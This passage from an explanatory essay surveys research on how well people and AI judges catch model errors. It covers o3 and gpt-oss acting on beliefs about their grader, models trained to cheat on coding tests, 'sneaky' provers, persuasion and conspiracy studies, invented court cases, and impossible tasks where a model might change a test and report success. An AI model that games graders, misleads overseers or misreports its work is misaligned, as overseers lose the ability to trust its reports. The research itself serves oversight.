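A test that tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports showed a similar difference. The method also detected the effects of training a model to cheat. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, beliefs about the grader shifted one feature of its coding style by 33 percentage points on average, and by 86 points in a version that had learned to cheat on coding tests.

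A single fact, what the grader rewards, determined whether the late snapshot mostly kept its promises or mostly broke them. The early snapshot learned from the same documents but changed much less. Further training seems to have made the model more inclined to act on what it knew about its judge. The researchers considered whether later snapshots had simply learned the documents better, but neither this nor the other explanations they examined could account for the change.

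A model that seeks reward doesn't always cheat. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026), Meinke, who supervised the o3 research, gives the example of a model that could rig its tests but decides not to because a grader would probably notice. Meinke notes that this model behaves as intended, though not for the right reasons. It would lose that reason to hold back wherever it expected the grader to notice nothing, so its misbehavior could be concentrated where its judge is least informed, like the deliberate errors of model B. The o3 experiment didn't test this, since nobody measured whether an overseer would have noticed the broken promises.

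The evidence of an increase during training also comes from a single run, tested mostly on short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the increase with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training. The replication did not find it. This could mean that Olmo 3 did not become reward-seeking or that the documents did not work on it. Højmark and colleagues, who needed many attempts to get the documents to work, had warned that a negative result on a new model could have either explanation.

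### Why a trait can spread without a reward of its own

No one at OpenAI set out to reward o3 for thinking about its grader. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains how such a trait can spread anyway, using the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in a trait's average level after one round of selection as

change = Cov(*w*, *z*) / mean of *w*

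where *z* is 1 for outputs with the trait and 0 for the others, *w* is how strongly training favours each output, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive when outputs with the trait tend to score higher.

The uninformed rater from the start of this section approved 70% of polished arguments and 50% of plain ones. Suppose half of the model's arguments are polished and training favours each kind in proportion to its approval. The covariance between polish and approval is 0.05 and the mean approval is 0.6, so the share of polished arguments grows by 0.05/0.6, or about 8 points, in the first round, from 50% to 58%. After ten rounds it is 97%. This can happen even if the rater meant only to reward arguments that seemed right.

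In a small simulation, the paper's researchers rewarded one quality but not a trait correlated with it. The trait became more common when they made the correlation positive and rarer when they made it negative. A trait that appears in none of the outputs can't spread, however useful it would be.

Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, offer a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, including seeking reward. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests the same. Working out what the grader rewards can help on every task, while a trick for passing one set of tests earns no reward on a different task.

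Broad knowledge could help a model win a judge's approval, because a model that knows how graders work can better guess what they will accept. But neither the equation nor the framework requires the model to know more than its judge. Training reinforces traits that go with higher scores, and traits such as polish can affect the score more when the judge can't recognise right answers. Developers can also deliberately train models to be persuasive, as researchers have done with political chatbots.

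### Training for answers that a weaker judge can check

Training might also make errors easier for a judge to find. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using school mathematics problems with known answers. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A larger model, the prover, earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts when its role is "helpful", and for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts when its role is "sneaky". The verifier then trains on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones, and the cycle repeats.

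During training, the helpful prover solved more problems and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions, even though the prover had trained only against a small model, but they became less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's. Training against a weak judge therefore made correct solutions clearer and wrong ones more convincing, depending on what was rewarded.

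This training differs from ordinary RLHF mainly in using an answer key. The helpful prover gets no credit for a wrong solution, however convincing it is, and less credit for a correct solution that the verifier can't follow. A prover rewarded only for correct answers can reach higher accuracy, because it can use any reasoning that works and doesn't have to keep it simple enough for a small model. Debate training, as in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, has a similar aim.

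The method suits mathematics better than recalled facts, such as the hearsay rule, because recalled facts have no steps to check. If the answer key were out of date, training would reward the prover for stating the old rule as clearly as possible.

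## Experiments on persuasion, fluency and confidence

Training a model on human approval rewards whatever makes people approve, which could be polish or something else. Persuasion experiments test more directly which features of a text make people believe it.

Most of these experiments measure how far an opinion moves, whereas an overseer has to accept or reject an answer. Suppose a message raises people's confidence in a false claim from 55% to 69%, which would be a large effect for a persuasion study. An overseer who accepts only claims he is at least 90% sure of would still reject the claim, but one who accepts anything above 60% would now accept it. These experiments also rarely require people to check anything, and many of the opinions concern political questions with no right answer. We therefore can't use a large effect on opinion to calculate how often overseers would catch a model's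 misbehavior.

### Statements that are easy to take in

Psychologists call the ease with which a person takes in a statement *processing fluency*. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true more often.

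Repetition has a similar effect, because a statement is easier to take in the second time. Judging a statement by that ease makes some sense, since people probably hear a true statement more often than any particular false alternative. A reader who can check the content has better evidence, but the man with the hearsay question has little else to go on.

People don't always use the relevant knowledge they have. In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found that repetition raised belief in statements that contradicted facts people knew, such as the claim that a sari is a short pleated skirt worn by Scots.

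Fluent writing used to be some guide to a writer's knowledge, because people who don't understand a subject usually explain it badly, but models write well even when they are wrong. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, asked people to evaluate several models' answers over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and accepted wrong answers that were well written.

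### Facts in bulk

Smooth writing is only part of what makes a model convincing. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 people in the UK. In each conversation, one of 19 models tried to persuade a person to adopt a position on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no such conversation. The researchers also used models to count and grade 466,769 factual claims, after testing these grades against those of professional fact-checkers.

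The models were most persuasive when they made many claims that looked like facts. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to people's moral values did worse than those given the simple instruction, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Across the eight strategies tested, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the experimental conditions.

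How developers trained a model often mattered more than its size. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for initial training was associated with a gain of 1.6 points. The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers assumed were the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

The researchers also made a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, more persuasive without changing it. They had it write at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and a reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched or slightly exceeded the older GPT-4o's. The small model gained no new facts, since it could already write all of those replies.

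The more persuasive setups were also less accurate. The share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower for the March version of GPT-4o than for the August version. When the researchers told the March version to provide facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. In the most persuasive setups, models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30% (roughly seven) were inaccurate. In the average setup, they made fewer than six, of which 16% (roughly one) were inaccurate.

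Adding true claims can make a false one harder to find with spot checks, but in this experiment the number of false claims grew proportionally faster than the number of true ones. Three random checks would find the one false claim among six claims half the time, and at least one of the seven false claims among 22 about 70% of the time. Adding claims makes an error harder to find only if nearly all of the added claims are true, which requires the model to have real knowledge. Spot checks would have exposed the most persuasive setups more easily, but the participants weren't there to check claims.

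A later experiment held the model's knowledge fixed and varied how much and how fast it could write. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set models against elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and researched them in advance. They took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. The models won by 4.1 points even after the debaters had practised against them. When the researchers held the models to about 51 words and 92 seconds per reply, the lead disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

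Slowing the models did not change what they knew, so their advantage over the debaters came from how much they could write. They still needed facts, or claims that looked like facts, to fill the extra text. In the first two experiments, the models' lead over human persuaders was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew more (5.4 points).

Newer models may put even more factual claims into their arguments. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which found that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent reduces its effect, gave a newer model the same persuasion instruction as the 2025 study. The newer model made 2.01 checkable claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the earlier study. The researchers think the change of model is the most obvious reason for the increase, but they didn't run a controlled comparison.

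### Whether the facts have to be true

False claims don't seem to have made the political chatbots more persuasive. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told a large Llama model to use made-up information, it persuaded people no better than when they told it to use facts. Conditions with more false claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The first test is weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, the inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making many claims than a cause of the chatbots' persuasiveness.

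Conspiracy theories are harder to promote using only true statements, since most of them are false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) extends the study mentioned earlier, in which a model told to use only true statements was still more than half as effective at misleading people. In the first three experiments, 2,724 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked with GPT-4o, which was instructed to argue either for or against the theory.

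| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | Share of its claims for the theory that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate information | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% |

GPT-4o was about as good at raising people's belief in a conspiracy theory as at lowering it, unless the researchers told it to be accurate. People also rated its arguments for a theory as stronger than its arguments against (4.1 and 3.8 out of 5 in the first experiment), though over a quarter of the claims supporting the theory were false. Costello and colleagues conclude that people can't check facts in the middle of a conversation, so a claim only has to look like a fact to persuade them.

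Instructing the model to be accurate cut the rise in belief by about two thirds, partly because in 15% of conversations the model didn't argue for the theory as instructed. In those conversations, it often began by laying out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. In the rest, belief still rose by about 8 points.

So banning falsehoods weakened the case for conspiracy theories, while encouraging them did not make political arguments more persuasive. A likely reason is that many true facts support each side of most political questions, while far fewer seem to support a conspiracy theory, such as the claim that the government sprays chemicals from aeroplanes. If so, false claims help a persuader mainly when there are too few suitable true ones. Wide knowledge would then make a misleading model harder to catch, because the more true but misleading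 facts it knows, the fewer falsehoods it has to invent.

A fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, tested newer models that were allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23 points, and 41% of its claims for them were false. Gemini 3 Pro raised belief by only 16 points, with 89% false, so a higher share of false claims did not bring more belief. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory whatever its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. It presumably had enough knowledge to argue for the theories, so the difference probably comes from how OpenAI trained it.

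In the same experiment, participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Arguments against a theory reduced the share of people who would publicly support it by 24 percentage points. Arguments for it raised that share by at most 9 points with any model, and none of these increases was statistically significant. Approving an answer is more like posting under one's own name than rating a belief on a slider, so the belief figures may overstate how readily people would approve the same claims.

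Corrections worked well. After the conversations in favour of a theory, the researchers told people that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell to about 6 points below its starting level. A critic with the right facts can evidently reverse much of the effect, though in ordinary use nobody would tell people which model had misled them.

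### Bad advice on questions with right answers

Overseers usually have to judge answers that are either right or wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. Participants then discussed five of the questions with a model that argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned, and answered those five again.

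On the last of the five questions, the model always argued against the participant's original answer. The researchers examined how often participants switched, depending on how accurate the model had been on the first four questions and whether participants had learned the correct answer after each one.

| Share of people who switched to the model's answer | Model right on the first four | Model wrong on the first four |
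|---|---|---|
| Question they were unsure about, with correct answers shown | 95% | 61% |
| Question they were unsure about, without correct answers | 90% | 89% |
| Question they were sure about, with correct answers shown | 67% | 21% |
| Question they were sure about, without correct answers | 38% | 48% |

In the bottom two rows, the participant's original answer was always right and the model's was always wrong, so the percentages show how often participants accepted a wrong answer. Participants were 95% confident on average before the model argued with them. Those who never saw the correct answers still abandoned their original answers in 38% to 48% of cases, and the rate did not differ significantly between a model with a perfect record and one that had been wrong every time.

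Much of the persuasive effect came from the argument itself. A message that stated the wrong answer, with no reasons and no chance to reply, persuaded people 17% of the time, compared with 42% for conversations.

What participants already knew partly protected them from wrong answers. On the questions they were unsure about, they followed false arguments as readily as true ones, and in the first experiment 51% had the right answer before the conversation and 47% afterwards. On the first question they discussed, one they had felt sure about, the model persuaded them 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong.

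People also had trouble telling deception from honest error. Those who saw the correct answers noticed when the model was often wrong. But when Jones and colleagues asked why it was wrong, participants thought honest mistakes were about as likely as the true explanation, which was that someone had told the model to mislead them. An overseer who assumes honest error may keep trusting a dishonest model on other subjects.

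In the last experiment, some of the advisers were other participants, who had answered the same questions themselves and presumably knew little more than the people they advised. They persuaded people to accept a false answer 33% of the time, compared with 63% for GPT-5. That gap fits the idea that knowledge makes false advice more convincing, but GPT-5's messages were also about four times as long. In addition, only five of the 30 questions were about plain facts, so most of the model's advantage may have been in reasoning.

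This was closer to inspection than a political conversation is, but participants couldn't look anything up, and conversations in the first experiment lasted only 1.2 minutes on average.

### How sure an answer sounds

Laypeople may not notice errors in medical advice. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, had 300 people without medical training rate answers to patients' questions. Doctors had written some of the answers, and a model had written the rest, which physicians had sorted into more and less accurate ones. Participants rated the less accurate ones about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers and said they were likely to follow them, so they evidently missed the inaccuracies the physicians saw. Because participants rated the answers rather than accepting or rejecting them, the study doesn't measure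 how often laypeople catch errors.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people models' answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length didn't make the answer more accurate.

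The models' internal confidence was a useful guide to their reliability, but their usual wording didn't reflect it. When Steyvers and colleagues changed the explanations to match that confidence, people's estimates of the models' reliability became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An honest model can therefore help an overseer who knows nothing about the subject by indicating when its confidence is low.

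Many models still don't ask for missing details unless prompted to. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 142 factual questions, each asked once in full and once with a key detail missing. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for the missing detail about a third of the time and otherwise mostly guessed.

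The models used a hedge such as "I think" or "might" in about 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones. Only 2% of the wrong answers used emphatic words like "definitely". Most were plain statements, as were most of the right answers. An overseer who rejected every hedged answer and accepted the rest would therefore have accepted 75.3% of the wrong answers and rejected one in nine of the right ones.

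The models hedged their wrong answers about as often when a question was incomplete and they had to guess as when it was complete (27% against 22%, a difference that could be due to chance). They were also wrong more often on specialist questions than on general ones (57% against 34%), and specialist questions are where a non-expert most needs a warning. But these were five open models with their reasoning turned off or set to its lowest level, so stronger models may hedge more usefully.

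### More lenient, or less able to judge

An explanation can make a judge accept more wrong answers in two ways. Suppose the judge scores each answer by how right it looks and accepts those above a threshold. The explanation may lead him to lower the threshold, so he accepts more right answers and more wrong ones. Or it may make the scores of right and wrong answers overlap more, so he is less able to tell them apart wherever he sets the threshold.

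Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*. They asked 14 models to judge proposed answers to 180 questions about images, such as medical scans and charts. The proposed answers to 96 of the questions were wrong. The models judged the same answers with no explanation, with a plain explanation, with step-by-step reasoning, and with arguments that used deliberate persuasion techniques.

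| | No explanation | Plain explanation | Step-by-step reasoning | Deliberate persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% | 29.9% |
| Right answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% | 11.7% | 12.6% |

The catch rate fell by about 13 percentage points, but the share of right answers that the judges rejected also fell, by about 11 points. Their overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%, so anyone who looked only at accuracy would have missed the drop in the catch rate.

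Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for judgements like these, gives each effect its own number. If *W* is the share of wrong answers rejected and *R* the share of right answers rejected, then

ability to tell them apart = *z*(*W*) − *z*(*R*)

strictness = ½ [*z*(*W*) + *z*(*R*)]

where *z* turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For the averages in the table, a plain explanation moves strictness from −0.46 to −0.84, while ability goes from 0.54 to 0.61. Cai and colleagues calculated both numbers for each judge and found the same pattern. On average the judges became clearly more lenient, with no clear change in their ability to tell right from wrong.

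The harm this does depends on how often the answers are wrong. If 50 answers in 100 are wrong, a plain explanation leads the judge to accept about 6 more wrong answers and reject about 5 fewer right ones. If only 5 are wrong, the judge accepts less than one additional wrong answer and rejects about 10 fewer right ones. A lenient judge may therefore suit a knowledgeable, honest model. The trade-off is different for a model that gives wrong answers on purpose, because the judge would be just as lenient toward its explanations.

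An explanation had this effect only if it supported the particular answer. Generic text with no relevant content made the judges very slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much stricter. Across 41 persuasion techniques, arguments that sounded more persuasive did not lower the catch rate any further. But rhetoric did influence human judges in Liu and colleagues' debates about detective stories, so this result may not apply to people.

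A writer can mislead judges that know as much as it does. GPT-5.4 mini wrote all the answers and explanations in the main test. The larger GPT-5.4 rejected 35% of the wrong answers when they came without an explanation, but 27% when they came with one. On a separate set of easy questions, the judges could answer 93% correctly themselves, yet persuasive explanations lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%. This drop was smaller than on the main questions, which may mean that knowing the answer helps, though the two sets also differed in other ways.

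Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna did not become more lenient, and rejected at least as many wrong answers with explanations as without. Cai and colleagues also tried remedies on ten of the judges. Telling them to be conservative and having them answer the question before judging each raised the average catch rate, but the benefit varied from judge to judge. A non-expert can also be conservative, but will then reject more right answers. Answering first helps him less, because he doesn't know the answer. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers gave their own estimates first, and most still seem to have followed GPT-4.

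## Errors found in deployed systems

Experimenters know which answers are wrong because they have an answer key or experts to mark them. In ordinary use, nobody marks most answers, so an error becomes known only if somebody notices it. Unlike most experiments, field reports draw on questions people really ask and errors that occur at their natural rate. But they can't show what share of errors people catch, because nobody knows how many went unnoticed. If reported errors double in a year, models may be making more mistakes, more people may be using them, or users may have become better at checking.

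Two people who check the same answers separately can estimate how many errors they both missed. Suppose one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second checker found half of the first one's errors. If he finds half of all errors, his 15 imply a total of about 30. Together they found 25, so they both missed about five. This estimate is too low when some errors are hard for everyone to notice. Two laypeople who have never heard of the amendment to Rule 801 will both accept an answer that states the old rule, and comparing their lists won't reveal the error.

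### Wrong answers in place of no answer

Researchers can avoid the problem by collecting many answers from a model and marking all of them. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) did this in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, with 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 from OpenAI's GPT series, Meta's LLaMA series and the open BLOOM project. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and reformatting information. The researchers sorted about 4.2 million responses into correct, wrong and *avoidant*, which included refusals, evasions and text that wasn't an answer.

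The later models trained to follow instructions were right more often than the early ones, but they also gave more wrong answers because they avoided far fewer questions. GPT-4 avoided almost none.

Suppose an older model gets 40 of 100 questions right, avoids 40 and gets 20 wrong, while a newer one gets 60 right, avoids 5 and gets 35 wrong. The newer model knows more, but its overseer faces 35 wrong answers instead of 20. Zhou and colleagues divided the number of wrong answers by the number of wrong and avoidant answers combined to measure how often a model errs instead of avoiding a question. In this example, the ratio rises from 33% to 88%. Wider knowledge should lower a model's error rate unless the model also starts answering questions it used to avoid.

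The BLOOM models and some of the LLaMA models came in pairs, one with only initial training and one that developers had trained further to follow instructions. Both versions learned from the same initial text, the source of most of a model's facts. The further-trained versions avoided fewer questions and were wrong more often, so much of the change probably came from how developers trained the models to respond. Scale mattered too, since wrong answers also became more common with size among models without the further training.

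Later models avoided fewer questions, but this was a smaller loss than it sounds, because early models often "avoided" a question by producing text that nobody could read as an answer. When later models did avoid a question, they more often admitted that they didn't know. Still, users who got gibberish could tell that they had no answer.

Zhou and colleagues then asked people recruited online, mostly non-experts, to mark outputs as correct, avoidant or wrong, or to say they were unsure. False acceptances, in which people marked wrong outputs as correct, were rare only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams. Anyone can confirm that "quoting" uses the letters of "ngiotuq", but confirming the largest city within 98 km of Altea requires a map and population figures. People could tell which questions were hard, but they didn't reject more of the answers to those questions, even though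 the models got more of them wrong.

Landymore reports in *The Most Sophisticated AIs Are Most Likely to Lie, Worrying Research Finds* that participants misjudged between 10% and 40% of the answers. This range counts both wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected, so it doesn't give the false acceptance rate. If 40 answers in 100 are wrong and people misjudge 20 of the 100, they might have accepted 20 of the wrong answers, or accepted none of them and rejected 20 right ones.

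Unlike model B's errors, which were all on obscure points, these errors also occurred on easy questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones, and no LLaMA model got 60% right even at the lowest level of difficulty. An overseer therefore couldn't infer from a model's success on hard questions that it was safe on simple ones.

These results are now dated, and the study left out models that use tools or reason at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures by newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these anecdotes don't show how common such failures were. Artificial Analysis' hallucination rate is nearly the same ratio as Zhou and colleagues' measure. Gemini 4 Argon's rate of 4% shows that a recent model can learn to leave a question unanswered.

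### Mistakes that better models share

Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) warns that people might stop checking facts altogether if AI is accurate often enough. Asking a second model for a check would not always help. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, the models answered nearly every question correctly, but on the hardest questions different companies' models gave identical wrong answers. The errors clustered in questions that needed probability calculations or involved science that was still changing.

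Some errors occur even when every individual fact is correct. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* describes summaries that drew broader conclusions than the original articles. Newer models such as GPT-4o did this more than older ones. The researchers suspect that the people who rate answers during training prefer ones that sound widely applicable. Readers could catch the exaggeration by checking the summary against the article, but most people ask for a summary to avoid reading the original.

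Readers can miss a model's errors even when they know the subject thoroughly. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), scientists judged a model's answers about their own papers, so they knew the material at least as well as the model did. They readily noticed answers that were wrong or incomplete, but were more likely to overlook subtle fabrications and faulty citations until the researchers gave them a list of 20 kinds of error to look for.

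The problems the scientists noticed depended on what they knew. One answer described how engineers had tested an array of microphones before putting it into service. A scientist who knew the project saw that the answer left out the first main test, which had taught the team most of its lessons. The model's developer marked the same answer only as lacking detail. The study's second phase had ten scientists and no comparison group, so the finding that the list helped is tentative. This list came from experts, whereas the lists that didn't help the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study came from GPT-4.

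### Court cases that don't exist

Invented court cases are among the best-documented errors of deployed models. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions that deal with fabricated material from AI. It had more than 500 entries by November 2025.

An early example is *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal court in New York decided in June 2023. A passenger had sued the airline over an injury, and his lawyers filed a brief citing six nonexistent decisions that one of them had got from ChatGPT. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the decisions. When Judge Kevin Castel ordered the passenger's lawyers to produce copies, they filed text that ChatGPT had written. Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and found that they had acted in bad faith by standing by the decisions after others had questioned them.

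A legal citation is easy to fake because its form is regular: two parties' names, a volume number, the abbreviation of a series of law reports, a page, a court and a year. A model trained on thousands of citations can produce a new one in the right form even if it has no information about a matching case. Readers are used to taking a precise reference as a sign that someone has looked it up. The lawyer who used ChatGPT had been practising for about 30 years and said it hadn't occurred to him that the program could make up cases. When he asked whether one of them was real, ChatGPT answered yes.

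The invented citations got through because of the model's command of legal style, not because of a knowledge gap. The cases did not exist, so the model could not have learned them, and the lawyer knew a good deal of law. A model that had learned more real cases could more often have cited those instead of inventing others. The imitation was imperfect, though, and Castel called the legal analysis in one of the supposed decisions gibberish. A careful reader with legal training might have reached the same view without a database.

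Anyone can expose an invented case by searching for its name, even without knowing any law, and in litigation the opposing lawyer has a strong reason to search. When someone asks a chatbot about a dispute at home, no opposing lawyer checks the answer. If he drops his claim because of an invented case, the error will probably never be recorded in a database.

This makes the count a poor guide to which legal errors are most common. When a model cites a real case for something the court never decided, a search for the case name will find it, and the reader has to understand the decision to notice the mistake. The out-of-date answer on hearsay would be even harder to catch by checking its citations, because the rule it cites and the old cases that apply it are all real.

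### A sign error in 722 manuscripts

Mathematics has a kind of checking that law lacks. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on.

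Three withdrawals in 722 is about 0.4%, but that counts only the errors people had found after one day. It also overstates the number of separate mistakes, since all three withdrawals came from the same one. Such dependence makes a large body of work fragile, because one mistake can invalidate several papers that a reader would have counted as separate successes.

The public manuscripts are also a selection. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, so the release covered roughly one in eleven of them. An error rate for the manuscripts is therefore weak evidence of how often the model makes mistakes when it tries a problem.

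A wrong sign is visible on the page, but one of the withdrawn manuscripts was about Weil classes on abelian eightfolds, a subject in algebraic geometry, and few people could read it closely enough to notice such an error. A *proof checker* removes the need for such a reader at this stage. The author writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program confirms that every step follows from earlier steps and a fixed set of rules. Suppose a proof replaces −(a − b) with −a − b. The correct result is b − a, and no rule in Lean justifies the replacement, so the checker rejects the step regardless of how well the surrounding text reads or how obscure the subject is.

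According to the Xena Project, which encourages mathematicians to use Lean, about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check (*...and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026). Readers can use this code to verify the formally stated results in those roughly 325 papers, but they still depend on specialists for the other 400 or so.

Someone also has to check that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. One can therefore prove that a − b is never negative for natural numbers a and b, which is false of ordinary subtraction. The proof is correct, but a reader who doesn't know the convention could misread what it proves. Checking a statement and its definitions still takes knowledge, but is usually much less work than checking the whole argument.

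Computer scientists have also begun to check the people who submit papers. The program committee of STOC, a leading theoretical computer science conference, writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference's experimental rules limit each author to five submissions, make submissions public under their authors' names, and require a video in which an author explains the work. The rules allow both authors and reviewers to use AI.

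A proof checker can establish that a theorem is true even if no one understands it. The video tests whether at least one author does, though an author could explain a proof well even if it had a wrong sign in it. But an author who understands the paper can answer questions about it and is more likely to find the error himself. The limit on submissions addresses the shortage of reviewers' time, which was already scarce. The public list for 2027 showed 1,665 submissions in November, about twice as many as either of the previous two editions received.

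### Research plans and registration deadlines

Most professional work has no proof checker or answer key. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. It graded the results by the standards it applies to human work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

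*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on a second round in November, in which none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings.

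A non-expert could miss all of these faults. A reader has to know earlier work to see that a research idea is old, and has to know which finding matters most to see that a report has buried it. The validators of GPQA at least had four answers to choose from, one of them correct, but these graders had to know what good work looks like, and they judged it by one small organisation's standards. The models were poor substitutes for the graders because they preferred their own output to better work by people.

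Chatbots made much simpler errors about voting before the US midterm elections in November 2026. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, commissioned a test of seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Google's AI search summaries. By late October, the researchers had collected 151,872 answers on 63 closely fought races, as Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The answers averaged about ten citations each. Voters can use these citations to check an answer, but the citations may also give the impression that someone has already verified it.

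Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the October results that the broadcaster NPR reported. On questions about how, when and where to vote, 13.9% of answers were wrong or out of date. 5.9% of answers contained a mistake that could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. Claude, for instance, gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones.

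Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude was wrong or out of date about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic objected that the test had partly used its developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web version (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). An earlier study found nearly a third of voting answers incomplete or outdated (Nix, 2026, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*), but that figure isn't directly comparable, since an answer can be incomplete without being wrong.

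Anthropic also makes Claude Fable 5.1, which had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' test of factual recall that autumn. The contrast is only suggestive, because the voting test may have used a different Claude model, but it isn't surprising that a model can know many facts and still have last year's deadline. For this sort of question, it matters more whether the service looks up the current page and reads it correctly.

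A voter can also check the answer without training in election law, because state officials set the deadline and publish it on an official page. The error is therefore easy to catch if the voter thinks to check. He is more likely to think of it than the man with the hearsay question, because people generally know that dates change from one election to the next.

### Claiming to finish an impossible task

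Testers can also make a model's false claim obvious by choosing a task that can't be done. Suppose a user asks for a function that adds two numbers, but one of the tests requires 2 + 2 to equal 5. No program can add correctly and pass every test. An honest model will point out the conflict, while a dishonest one might write a function that adds correctly except for 2 + 2, or change the test, and then report success.

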